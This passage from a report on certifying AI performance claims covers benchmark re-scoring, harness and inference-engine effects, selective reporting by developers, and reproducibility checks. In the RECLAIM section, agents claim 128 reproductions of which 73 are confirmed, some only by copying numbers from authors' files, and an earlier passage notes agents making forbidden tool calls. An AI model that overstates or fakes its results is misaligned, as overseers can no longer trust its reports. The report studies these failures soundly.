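With such a card, a reader who disagrees with a scoring rule can apply another one to the same outputs. Masters and colleagues did this with existing records from several benchmarks. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% under a different definition of a pass. On a customer-service test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places when the grader changed. Readers can also use old records to investigate new questions. In one public release, 20.6% of the responses that the original test had certified as safe came from agents that had made forbidden tool calls.

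If a model graded the answers, the records must also include the grader's inputs, its instructions and each of its decisions, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend. Without them, nobody can tell whether a surprising score came from the system or the grader.

A rollout card cannot prove that the records are genuine or complete. A tester could run a test five times and publish a perfect card for only the best run. To make this harder, the laboratory can register each run with an outside party before it starts and deposit a hash of the outputs as soon as it ends. If the test set is secret, the laboratory can publish the records for a representative sample of cases and let the outside experts who inspect the set re-score the rest.

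For Detector D, the laboratory should save the detector's numerical score for every text as well as its verdict. A third party could then work out both error rates at any threshold. If the laboratory saved only the verdicts, a buyer who wanted to know the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.90 would have to pay for another test.

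## Why an independent test often gives a different score

Independent tests often confirm published scores. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading language models, one from each developer, with its own measurements on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
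| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

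Epoch AI used a one-sample z-test, which takes its own score as the true value and counts how many standard errors away the published score lies:

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

For Llama 4 Maverick, z is (69.8 − 67.0) / 2.8, or 1. If only chance separated the two scores, a z at least this far from zero would occur 32% of the time. This probability is the p-value. Testers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight models came close to either threshold, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

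But the test could have missed fairly large exaggerations. With these standard errors, the difference would have been significant only if the published score was about 4 points too high for Grok 4, or 6 points too high for Opus 4.1. Most of the standard error comes from the choice of questions, but both sides used the same questions, so comparing the results question by question would have been more sensitive. Excluding Mistral's figure, which came from a third party, six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If published scores were equally likely to be higher or lower, six or more out of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence of a small upward bias.

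The comparison also covers only one model per developer and one benchmark, and a multiple-choice test leaves less room for differences in set-up than a long task with tools. Even on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI once found a large gap. Anthropic had reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but cannot say which ones, because benchmark administrators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

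### Tracing a gap

A certifier who finds a gap between the two scores can look for its cause in the following order, which starts with the checks that need the least cooperation from the developer and leaves any accusation until last.

| Possible cause | What the certifier does | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance | Compares the two runs case by case, or the totals if nothing else exists | The gap is no larger than random variation would produce, and repeat runs shrink or reverse it |
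| 2. A different system | Compares file hashes, or model names and dates | The files differ, or the developer confirms that it tested another version |
| 3. A different harness or settings | Reruns the test with the developer's set-up, then changes one thing at a time | The score moves to the reported figure when a particular setting changes |
| 4. Different test items | Scores both runs on the cases they share | The gap disappears on the shared cases |
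| 5. Selective reporting | Asks for a log of every run, including abandoned ones | The reported figure is the best of several |
| 6. A false claim | Compares the wording of the claim with the evidence the developer had when making it | No test under the stated conditions supports the figure |

Several causes can contribute to the gap between the reported and independent scores, so the certifier should keep looking until the causes it has found explain all of it. A gap that appears only on new test items suggests contamination.

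Case-by-case records matter even for the first check. Suppose a developer reports 950 correct answers out of 1,000 and the laboratory finds 930 on the same cases. If the certifier has only the totals and treats them as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000), or 1.06 percentage points. The 2-point gap then has a z of 1.9 and could be due to chance. But if the records show that 30 cases were correct only in the developer's run and 10 only in the laboratory's, the certifier can test those 40 cases directly. If the runs differed only by chance, each of these cases would be equally likely to be correct in either run. The z is then (30 − 10) / √40, or 3.2, and the certifier should look for another cause.

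### The software and the company that run the model

Running a downloaded model requires an inference engine, a program that loads the model's weights and generates the answers. Testers rarely thought of the engine as a setting. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks with five popular engines and a reference program. They used the same weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware throughout, and averaged each result over twelve random seeds.

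The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model called DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. It scored 78.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. The model's answers differed between the two programs on 27% of the questions, so its behaviour changed more than the gap in scores shows.

Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to two Ollama defaults. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of each prompt and applied a penalty for repeated words, which damages long written reasoning. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Together these gains exceed the gap, so they probably overlap. A tester who knows about such defaults can correct them.

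Rounding is harder to control. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If this changes one word early in an answer, everything after it may change too. Individual optimisations that affect rounding moved scores on GPQA Diamond by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions, in no consistent direction.

Most of the gaps were much smaller than 16.6 points. For the larger Qwen3 30B on GSM8K, all six programs agreed to within 0.1 points. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found similar unevenness in three models of about a billion parameters each. The vLLM engine almost exactly reproduced the reference scores of two models but shifted the third's by 2.5 points on average, so a certifier cannot apply a standard correction for an engine. When each framework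 ran with its own default settings, Masoudian and colleagues attributed about 39% of the variance between frameworks to the software itself, and the rest to random sampling and different defaults. This split is approximate because the causes can interact.

A customer who rents access to a model usually doesn't choose the engine that runs it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, and every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests. One model performed the same at all three reasoning-effort levels because the requested level did not reach Amazon's service correctly through an intermediary. Epoch AI calls the host the biggest source of variation, especially for open models. Epoch AI normally clears errors before publishing a score, but here it counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong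 answers. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much the host would affect a careful test, although a buyer using an unreliable host would experience such failures too.

Harnesses matter most when a model has to work through many steps. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the one most testers use.

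### GPT-6 Astra and its two harnesses

In September 2026, one organisation could truthfully have reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and another that it scored 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal, and are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that created the test, ran the model with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

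| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when the record of the game gets too long, summarises it (OpenAI calls this compaction).

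The gap here comes from the harness, not from either of the causes covered by the first two checks in the procedure. The same foundation tested the same model, and the adapter was ahead by at least 35.9 points at every effort level. That is far too much for chance, even though ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness hid what its models could do. It said the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding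 product, Codex. On this view, the harness is part of the system, and a test without these features measures a setup that few customers use.

ARC Prize uses a minimal harness because extra software can hide what the model itself can do. A shared interface lets it compare models on equal terms, and it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the first score was due to the strategy for that game that people had built into the harness.

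This concern is much weaker for Astra. The two settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI offers them to any developer who uses its interface. A buyer who turns them on gets the system that scored over 98%, so that figure is more useful to them. The 62.7% is a better guide for someone whose own software discards the model's reasoning. Both figures measure the model together with a harness, including the one from the standard harness.

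A certificate should therefore give the score obtained with the harness that buyers will use, name the harness and the effort level next to the figure, and report results from any other harness on a separate line. ARC Prize now labels and reports its two sets of results separately. A certificate should also compare systems only when they ran under the same conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentions only in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

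### Choosing among true scores

A developer can raise a published score just by choosing which result to report. OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This choice matters little for Astra with the adapter, where the highest of the six results is only 1.6 points above their average. With the standard harness, the highest is 18 points above the average.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures also changed around the launch. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal test of software exploits rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might restore the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, the score of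 Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%. The private part of this set has only 41 problems, so the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that a company can also quickly rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves. The sequence of published numbers fits both explanations, so a certifier would need the log of runs and a dated reason for each change to distinguish them.

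Sometimes the developer also chooses which system's scores to publish. Forlini recalls that in 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version of the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known gap of recent years between a developer's score and an independent one involved most of the procedural causes. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

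On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed in a footnote to its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. By January, Fortune (2025) was describing "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians had not known about it.

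The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout. Even that test could have detected only a large advantage from knowing the solutions, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points.

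OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the model on FrontierMath, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports. Epoch AI, quoted in a Business Ghana report, said OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing per question, or a different set of problems in its own test. Epoch AI had used a newer version of FrontierMath with 290 problems, while an older version had 180.

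Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. If OpenAI used the 180 problems, the standard error of the gap is about 3.7 points, so the gap is roughly four standard errors. The change of problems doesn't fully explain the gap either, provided the new set contained the old one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, and a model that solved those 45 and none of the 110 added problems would still score 15.5% on the new set.

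OpenAI changed o3 between the December version and the release. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every computing tier of the released model was smaller than the version tested. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed.

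The set-up probably contributed as well. Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. He did not know how OpenAI got the higher scores, but suspected some mixture of extreme amounts of computing, tools, harness and voting among several answers. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini scored over 32% in OpenAI's test with a Python tool and 11% in Epoch AI's test.

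OpenAI's lower December score for o3 matched what Epoch AI later measured, so the company had published a figure close to the one customers would get, although its headline figure was higher. Nothing in this record shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or made up a result, and the different model and extra computing could plausibly explain the gap. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. Finding out would have required running the December model with the April set-up, and the released model with the December set-up, on the same problems.

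The benchmark both sides used was also faulty. Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026 after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed similar. The original o3 figures therefore probably understate how many sound problems either version of o3 could solve. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

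### A claim that failed

Workado's claim of 98% accuracy for its text detector, the subject of the FTC case described earlier, failed for a simpler reason. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised the model's 98.3% score on academic text and never tested the model on marketing copy. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results.

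According to the complaint, the much-quoted 53% is the share of machine-written, non-academic texts that the model correctly identified (53.2%). Its best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and machine-written non-academic text was 74.5%. If half the texts in that mixture were human and both figures come from the same test, the model recognised 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or 95.8%, of the human texts and wrongly flagged about 4%. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for the detector's ability to catch machine-written marketing copy, but not for its overall accuracy.

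The same students tested the same model both times, and the datasets were large enough to rule out chance, so the test items account for the drop from 98.3% to 74.5%. Workado also reported selectively, leaving out the worse results that the students had published. Its claim failed because it promised 98% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, which no test supported. A claim of 98.3% accuracy on research abstracts written by ChatGPT might have been acceptable.

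These remain allegations, which Workado neither admitted nor denied, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it when it made the claim. A certifier should also require evidence at the time of the claim, and can refuse a claim that lacks it without proving the claim false. Under the FTC's proposed terms, Workado has one day after making any claim about how well a detector works to describe the supporting evidence on its website.

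## Certification through publication: rerunning the code behind a paper

When asked for evidence of a performance claim, developers often cite a scientific paper. Reviewers normally judge the written paper and seldom run the system themselves, yet many readers treat acceptance by a respected conference or journal as a kind of certificate.

### What peer reviewers check

A good reviewer can notice when a test set is too small, the metric doesn't suit the task, the authors compared their method only with weak baselines, or a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. But a reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell whether the code has a bug or whether the authors reported only the best of several runs.

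*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) points out that machine learning relies mainly on conferences, whose short review periods leave no time to repeat experiments. Journal reviewers often lack the time or computing power too, so in practice venues accept the reported results on trust.

Some venues ask authors to fill in a checklist about their experiments, but hardly anyone verifies the answers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had a language model compare 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with their code. Code was available for 87 of the papers. The model could find the code behind every result it traced for only eight of the 100. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code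 or differences between the method described in the paper and the one in the code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial, so most of the discrepancies are probably real. A result may still be correct when its script is missing, but nobody can check how it was produced.

### From available code to new data

An outside party can check more than a paper's text in four steps, each more demanding than the last. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, awards badges that correspond to most of these steps.

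| Step | What the checker establishes | ACM badge |
|---|---|---|
| Materials are available | The code and data are in a permanent public archive | Artifacts Available |
| The code runs | The package is complete, documented and usable | Artifacts Evaluated – Functional, or Reusable if it is especially well structured |
| The published numbers come out | Another team gets the main results with the authors' materials | Results Reproduced |
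| The claim holds on new data | The system does about as well on cases the authors never had | None that requires it; Results Replicated comes closest |

The "Results Reproduced" badge requires someone to rerun the authors' code on the authors' data. For "Results Replicated", another team has to get the result with materials it developed independently. But that team may write its own program and still test it on the same public benchmark, in which case it would repeat any fault in the benchmark.

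ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the terms "Reproduced" and "Replicated" to match usage in other sciences. On a badge issued before 15 May 2020, "Replicated" means another team reran the authors' materials. ACM SIGIR, the society's information-retrieval group, says the badges do not measure a paper's scientific quality.

A rerun check also needs a rule for what counts as the same result. *Available Badges*, sysartifacts' guidance for computer-systems conferences, calls for results that are within an allowed tolerance and consistent with the paper's main claims. The checker can demand identical numbers from a program that always gives the same output, but training a model usually involves chance, so two runs will differ even when both are done honestly.

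The checker can set a reasonable tolerance from the spread between runs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and 95% of pairs will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s. With a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the checker should accept a gap of up to 1.4 points. This requires the authors to measure the spread, and the checker should fix the tolerance before the rerun.

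### Three schemes that certify reruns

The Reproducible Label in Pattern Recognition comes from RRPR, a workshop on reproducible research attached to the International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR). According to RRPR's *Reproducible Label*, authors with a paper accepted at the conference or one of its workshops can submit a public code repository. It must contain the code for the paper's experiments or figures, instructions, and scripts that install and run everything. The committee's reviewers follow the instructions and compare the output with the paper. The paper gets the label if the two are "consistent", a term the rules don't define.

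The reviewers do not read the source code. The label therefore means that this repository produced the paper's results, so other researchers can compare their own methods with the authors' actual implementation. The call for submissions allows a month for the check and mentions no fee. When RRPR reported on its first edition, two of the seven submitted papers had the label and five were still under review.

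CODECHECK is a community initiative that relies largely on volunteers. 4TU.ResearchData's *CODECHECK* describes a pilot service for researchers at four Dutch universities. The researcher supplies the software, the data, instructions, and a publication or preprint that presents the results. A volunteer or a member of the university's data staff then runs the code and checks that it reproduces the main figures, tables or datasets. The checker may ask the researcher to fix a problem during the check.

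If the check succeeds, a "Certificate of Reproducible Computation" goes into Zenodo, a public archive, and the software's web page gets a "Code Works" badge. The certificate covers only whether the code runs and produces the reported results, not scientific correctness or code quality. Most checks so far have taken less than a month.

The third scheme, cascad, is a non-profit French agency that works mainly in economics and management. Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded it in 2019, and it employs full-time engineers and part-time graduate students. cascad's *Guidelines for Authors* (2019) ask for the manuscript, the code for every table and figure, the data or directions for obtaining them, and a file listing the software versions, memory and computing time required. Pérignon, in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, sets out the check:

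1. The verifier confirms that the package is complete and meets the guidelines.
2. The verifier rebuilds the authors' computing environment, with the same operating system and software versions.
3. The verifier runs all the code.
4. The verifier compares every number in the tables, and the level, shape and position of every curve or point in the figures.
5. The verifier writes a report that lists each step, each problem and each discrepancy.

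When a journal orders the check from cascad, the journal's data editor decides whether the paper passes, because the agency may not know the standards of the field. This separates measuring from deciding, as the ISO/IEC vocabulary does. When authors apply directly, cascad issues the certificate itself if the results come out "with enough accuracy". By 2024 it had done about 80 checks for the journals of two economics associations. In a separate project, it reran the code of 168 research teams who had all analysed the same financial data, and reproduced the original results exactly in only 52% of cases.

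The agency can also check work on confidential data through an arrangement with CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to official records. A cascad employee accredited by France's statistical confidentiality committee works on a virtual machine that holds the code and the data, and has access only during the check. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* lists a duration of 15 to 30 days and a fee of €500. The centre covers its own costs for the first certification in a project and charges €2,000 for each later one.

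Readers of such a certificate still can't repeat the run, but they no longer have to rely only on the authors' word. A hospital could use the same arrangement to let an outsider rerun a test on patient records it cannot publish.

Under all three schemes, authors choose whether to apply, and only papers that pass the check receive a certificate. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing certificate, since the paper may have failed the check or its authors may never have applied.

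### How a perfect rerun can confirm a wrong result

Suppose researchers train a program to detect an illness in scans and test it on 1,000 scans. Through a mistake in preparing the files, 600 of the test scans are also in the training data, with their answers. The program has memorised these and gets all 600 right. It gets 75% of the other 400 right, which adds 300 correct answers, so the paper reports 90% accuracy.

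A checker who reruns the code with the same starting values will again get 900 correct answers out of 1,000, and the paper will be certified. If another team writes its own program but uses the same files, it will probably report about 90% too. Only a test on new patients, where the accuracy is about 75%, or a search for scans that appear in both the training and test files would expose the error.

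Duplicated cases are one form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model or the analysis. A model that predicts infections may also receive as input a prescription that a doctor wrote after diagnosing the infection. Researchers may also use all the data, including the test cases, to choose the most useful inputs. These errors are in the authors' code or data, so a rerun repeats them. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* raises the same worry about bugs in the authors' code that happen to improve the results.

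Leakage is common enough to matter. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published a survey that found reports of leakage in 17 fields that had adopted machine learning, affecting 294 papers. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a more recent count of 648 papers. These totals include only cases where someone looked for leakage, so they are a poor guide to the share of all papers affected.

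Iversen and colleagues audited a random sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers, so their results are a better guide to how common faults are. They found many technical bugs and some serious methodological problems, but incomplete code and mismatched descriptions were much more frequent. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences make such an audit part of peer review. Software would trace how the authors' program computes each metric and search the code for leakage, tuning on the test set, and results typed in by hand.

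A rerun can also reproduce a paper's results without supporting its larger claim. López-Moreno and colleagues describe an examination of 18 algorithms from leading conferences, of which only seven were reproducible. Simple rules of thumb could outperform six of those seven, so these six were not the advance that readers would have assumed.

### What machine-learning conferences require

Conferences began to address the problem in the late 2010s. A workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2017 led to a reproducibility challenge the following year, in which volunteers tried to reproduce conference papers. In 2019 NeurIPS combined such a challenge with a checklist for authors and a policy encouraging them to submit code. The challenge then continued independently every year.

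Reproducibility studies became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites studies of papers published since 2025 and welcomes failed reproductions as well as successful ones, which makes the track more informative than a scheme that publishes only successes. Each study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

Ordinary authors face much lighter demands. López-Moreno and colleagues reviewed the policies in force in 2026 and found that NeurIPS reviewers assess a reproducibility checklist, but the main track does not require authors to release code. ICLR requires neither code nor a reproducibility statement. AAAI considers its checklist when deciding on a paper. Among the journals they examined, only *IEEE Access* had a way to verify code after publication. Its staff award one badge for available code and another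 for code that runs and produces the outputs the authors describe.

López-Moreno and colleagues want every journal and conference to let independent researchers submit verification reports on published papers. Reviewers would check each report, and the paper's record would show a badge for a rerun or a replication. The proposal excludes badges for partial attempts and does not mention a badge for failure. *Position* (2025) proposes a conference track for refutations and critiques, which would fill part of that gap, arguing that flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them.

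### Rerunning papers with AI agents

AI agents could reduce the effort of rerunning a paper's code enough to make such checks routine. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and whatever materials their authors had released. For each paper, the study set in advance one result to reproduce, how closely the agents had to match it, and how much computing time they could use. For one paper, the target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images.

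| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest available agents might do considerably better. In the social sciences, Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 78% of the papers in one 2026 study, according to the AI company K-Dense. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that when agents work without the original code, more than 40% of the coefficients the strongest models produce match the published values exactly after rounding.

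An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 of their 400 attempts, Salunkhe and colleagues' agents ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Without a person's attempt for comparison, nobody can tell whether the agent, random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper caused the miss. The agents also gave up early, using on average 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts. In an earlier effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. The papers and time limits differed too much for a direct comparison, but a patient person can evidently reproduce many papers that lack code.

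A certifier also needs to check an agent's claim of success. The four agents claimed 128 reproductions, but a separate language model that graded the logs and outputs confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 and had 10 successful runs. In nine attempts, an agent only repeated a number from the authors' files. Three people graded the runs without seeing the grader's scores, and its verdicts on success agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.82. A certifier that uses agents should therefore accept only numbers it can trace to a run and have people review a sample of the verdicts.

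In the summer of 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised an exercise to reproduce papers from ICML. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible.

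Those falsifications should be treated with caution, because independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and later review overturned some of the refutations. Other findings held up. In one paper, the code used a different loss function from the theory, and in another, filler tokens had distorted the evaluation. Some authors confirmed the errors and began to correct them.

SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of all submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that SAI completed reruns of 105. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

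Many of the failures came from missing files, incomplete instructions or broken software. Leaving out experiments that did not run, stopped early or exceeded SAI's hardware raised the median share of reproduced claims from about 29% to between 42% and 50%. The low totals therefore partly reflect how well authors package their code. SAI also found discrepancies that packaging errors do not explain. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%.

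### Reports on open-weight models

Many developers announce language models in technical reports published without peer review. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 such reports on models whose weights anyone can download. The 40 were a random sample, balanced by year, of 64 eligible reports linked in a widely used software library.

| What the report contains | Reports out of 40 |
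|---|---|
| Any evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| Comparison models rerun under one set-up | 8 |
| Some or all comparison scores copied from other reports | 22 |
| More than one training run, or the spread between runs | 4 |
| The training data mixture, the amount of data and the computing used | 1 |

The count of eight outside evaluations is generous. It includes the Mistral 7B report because that report mentions an "independent human evaluation", which is far less than a certifier would need. But the count covers only what developers put in their reports. Outsiders can test any of these models after release, and groups such as Epoch AI often do.

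The copied scores are a more serious problem for a buyer. As the previous section showed, the same weights can score very differently in another harness or inference engine, so differences in a table that mixes measured and copied scores may partly reflect the testing software. Without repeated runs, a checker also lacks the spread of results needed to set a tolerance. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards gives that spread for training.

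Two language models coded the reports, and a third resolved their disagreements. A script confirmed that every quotation was real, but no person has checked whether the language models interpreted the passages correctly. The two coders agreed well on third-party evaluation, so the figure of eight is probably close to correct. The sample excludes models whose documentation links to no paper, and these are likely to have even less outside evidence supporting them.

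### When a rerun costs too much

Developers can object that nobody will pay to repeat the experiments behind a large model. SAI estimated that rerunning everything in a paper would cost a median of $8,900 across the 105 ICML papers. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of them and close to $2.2 million for the most expensive. Retraining a leading language model would cost far more. cTuning, which publishes guidance for reviewers of research code, accepts that some papers cannot earn the "Results Reproduced" badge because training alone may take weeks or months.

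A certificate of performance should tell a buyer how well the finished model works. A tester can measure that by running the existing weights on new cases, although long tests of agents can still be expensive. Repeating the training is necessary only to check a claim about the method, for example that a new training technique improves results.

A checker can test a claim about a method by running a smaller version of the experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest configuration that still supported each paper's central claim and allowed at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Attempts cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per confirmed reproduction once failures were included. *Review the Code, Not the Story* suggests a reduced set of tests for expensive experiments, plus a full-scale check of a sample. But in the Hugging Face exercise, limited tests left many claims undecided,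 and some short runs ended before a counterexample appeared.

Pérignon cites an estimate that 12 leading economics journals could cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330 per paper by sharing one verification team. The saving would probably be smaller in machine learning, because sharing a team would not reduce the computing needed, which made up 78% of the cost of Salunkhe and colleagues' experiment.

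Another approach is to certify the original run, so that nobody has to repeat it. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, describes a system in which the organisation that operates the computers, such as a university or a data centre, does the following:

1. It lists every file present before the run, with its hash.
2. It records the software, the timing, and whether the run was isolated from outside influence.
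3. It lists the files again afterwards, including the results.
4. It signs the whole record cryptographically.

A reader can then confirm that the results did not exist beforehand and that the listed code produced them. This works for confidential data and for models that are no longer available. Four of the ICML papers SAI examined depended on such models, so no later rerun could succeed. It would also fill a gap in existing certificates, which, as Vilhuber notes, often omit whether the verifier changed the code or had help from the authors.

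The record is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. A developer that trains a model on its own computers would be vouching for itself, unless an outsider controlled the recording. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output may eventually reduce that dependence. Neither method detects leakage, so a signed record of the scan classifier's test would still show 900 correct answers out of 1,000.

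## A scheme in operation: certifying face and fingerprint matchers

A laboratory that tests a face or fingerprint matcher can recruit new people and run a new test instead of repeating the original one. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body for login standards, has built a certification scheme around such tests. It writes the requirements, accredits the laboratories that do the testing, and issues the certificates.

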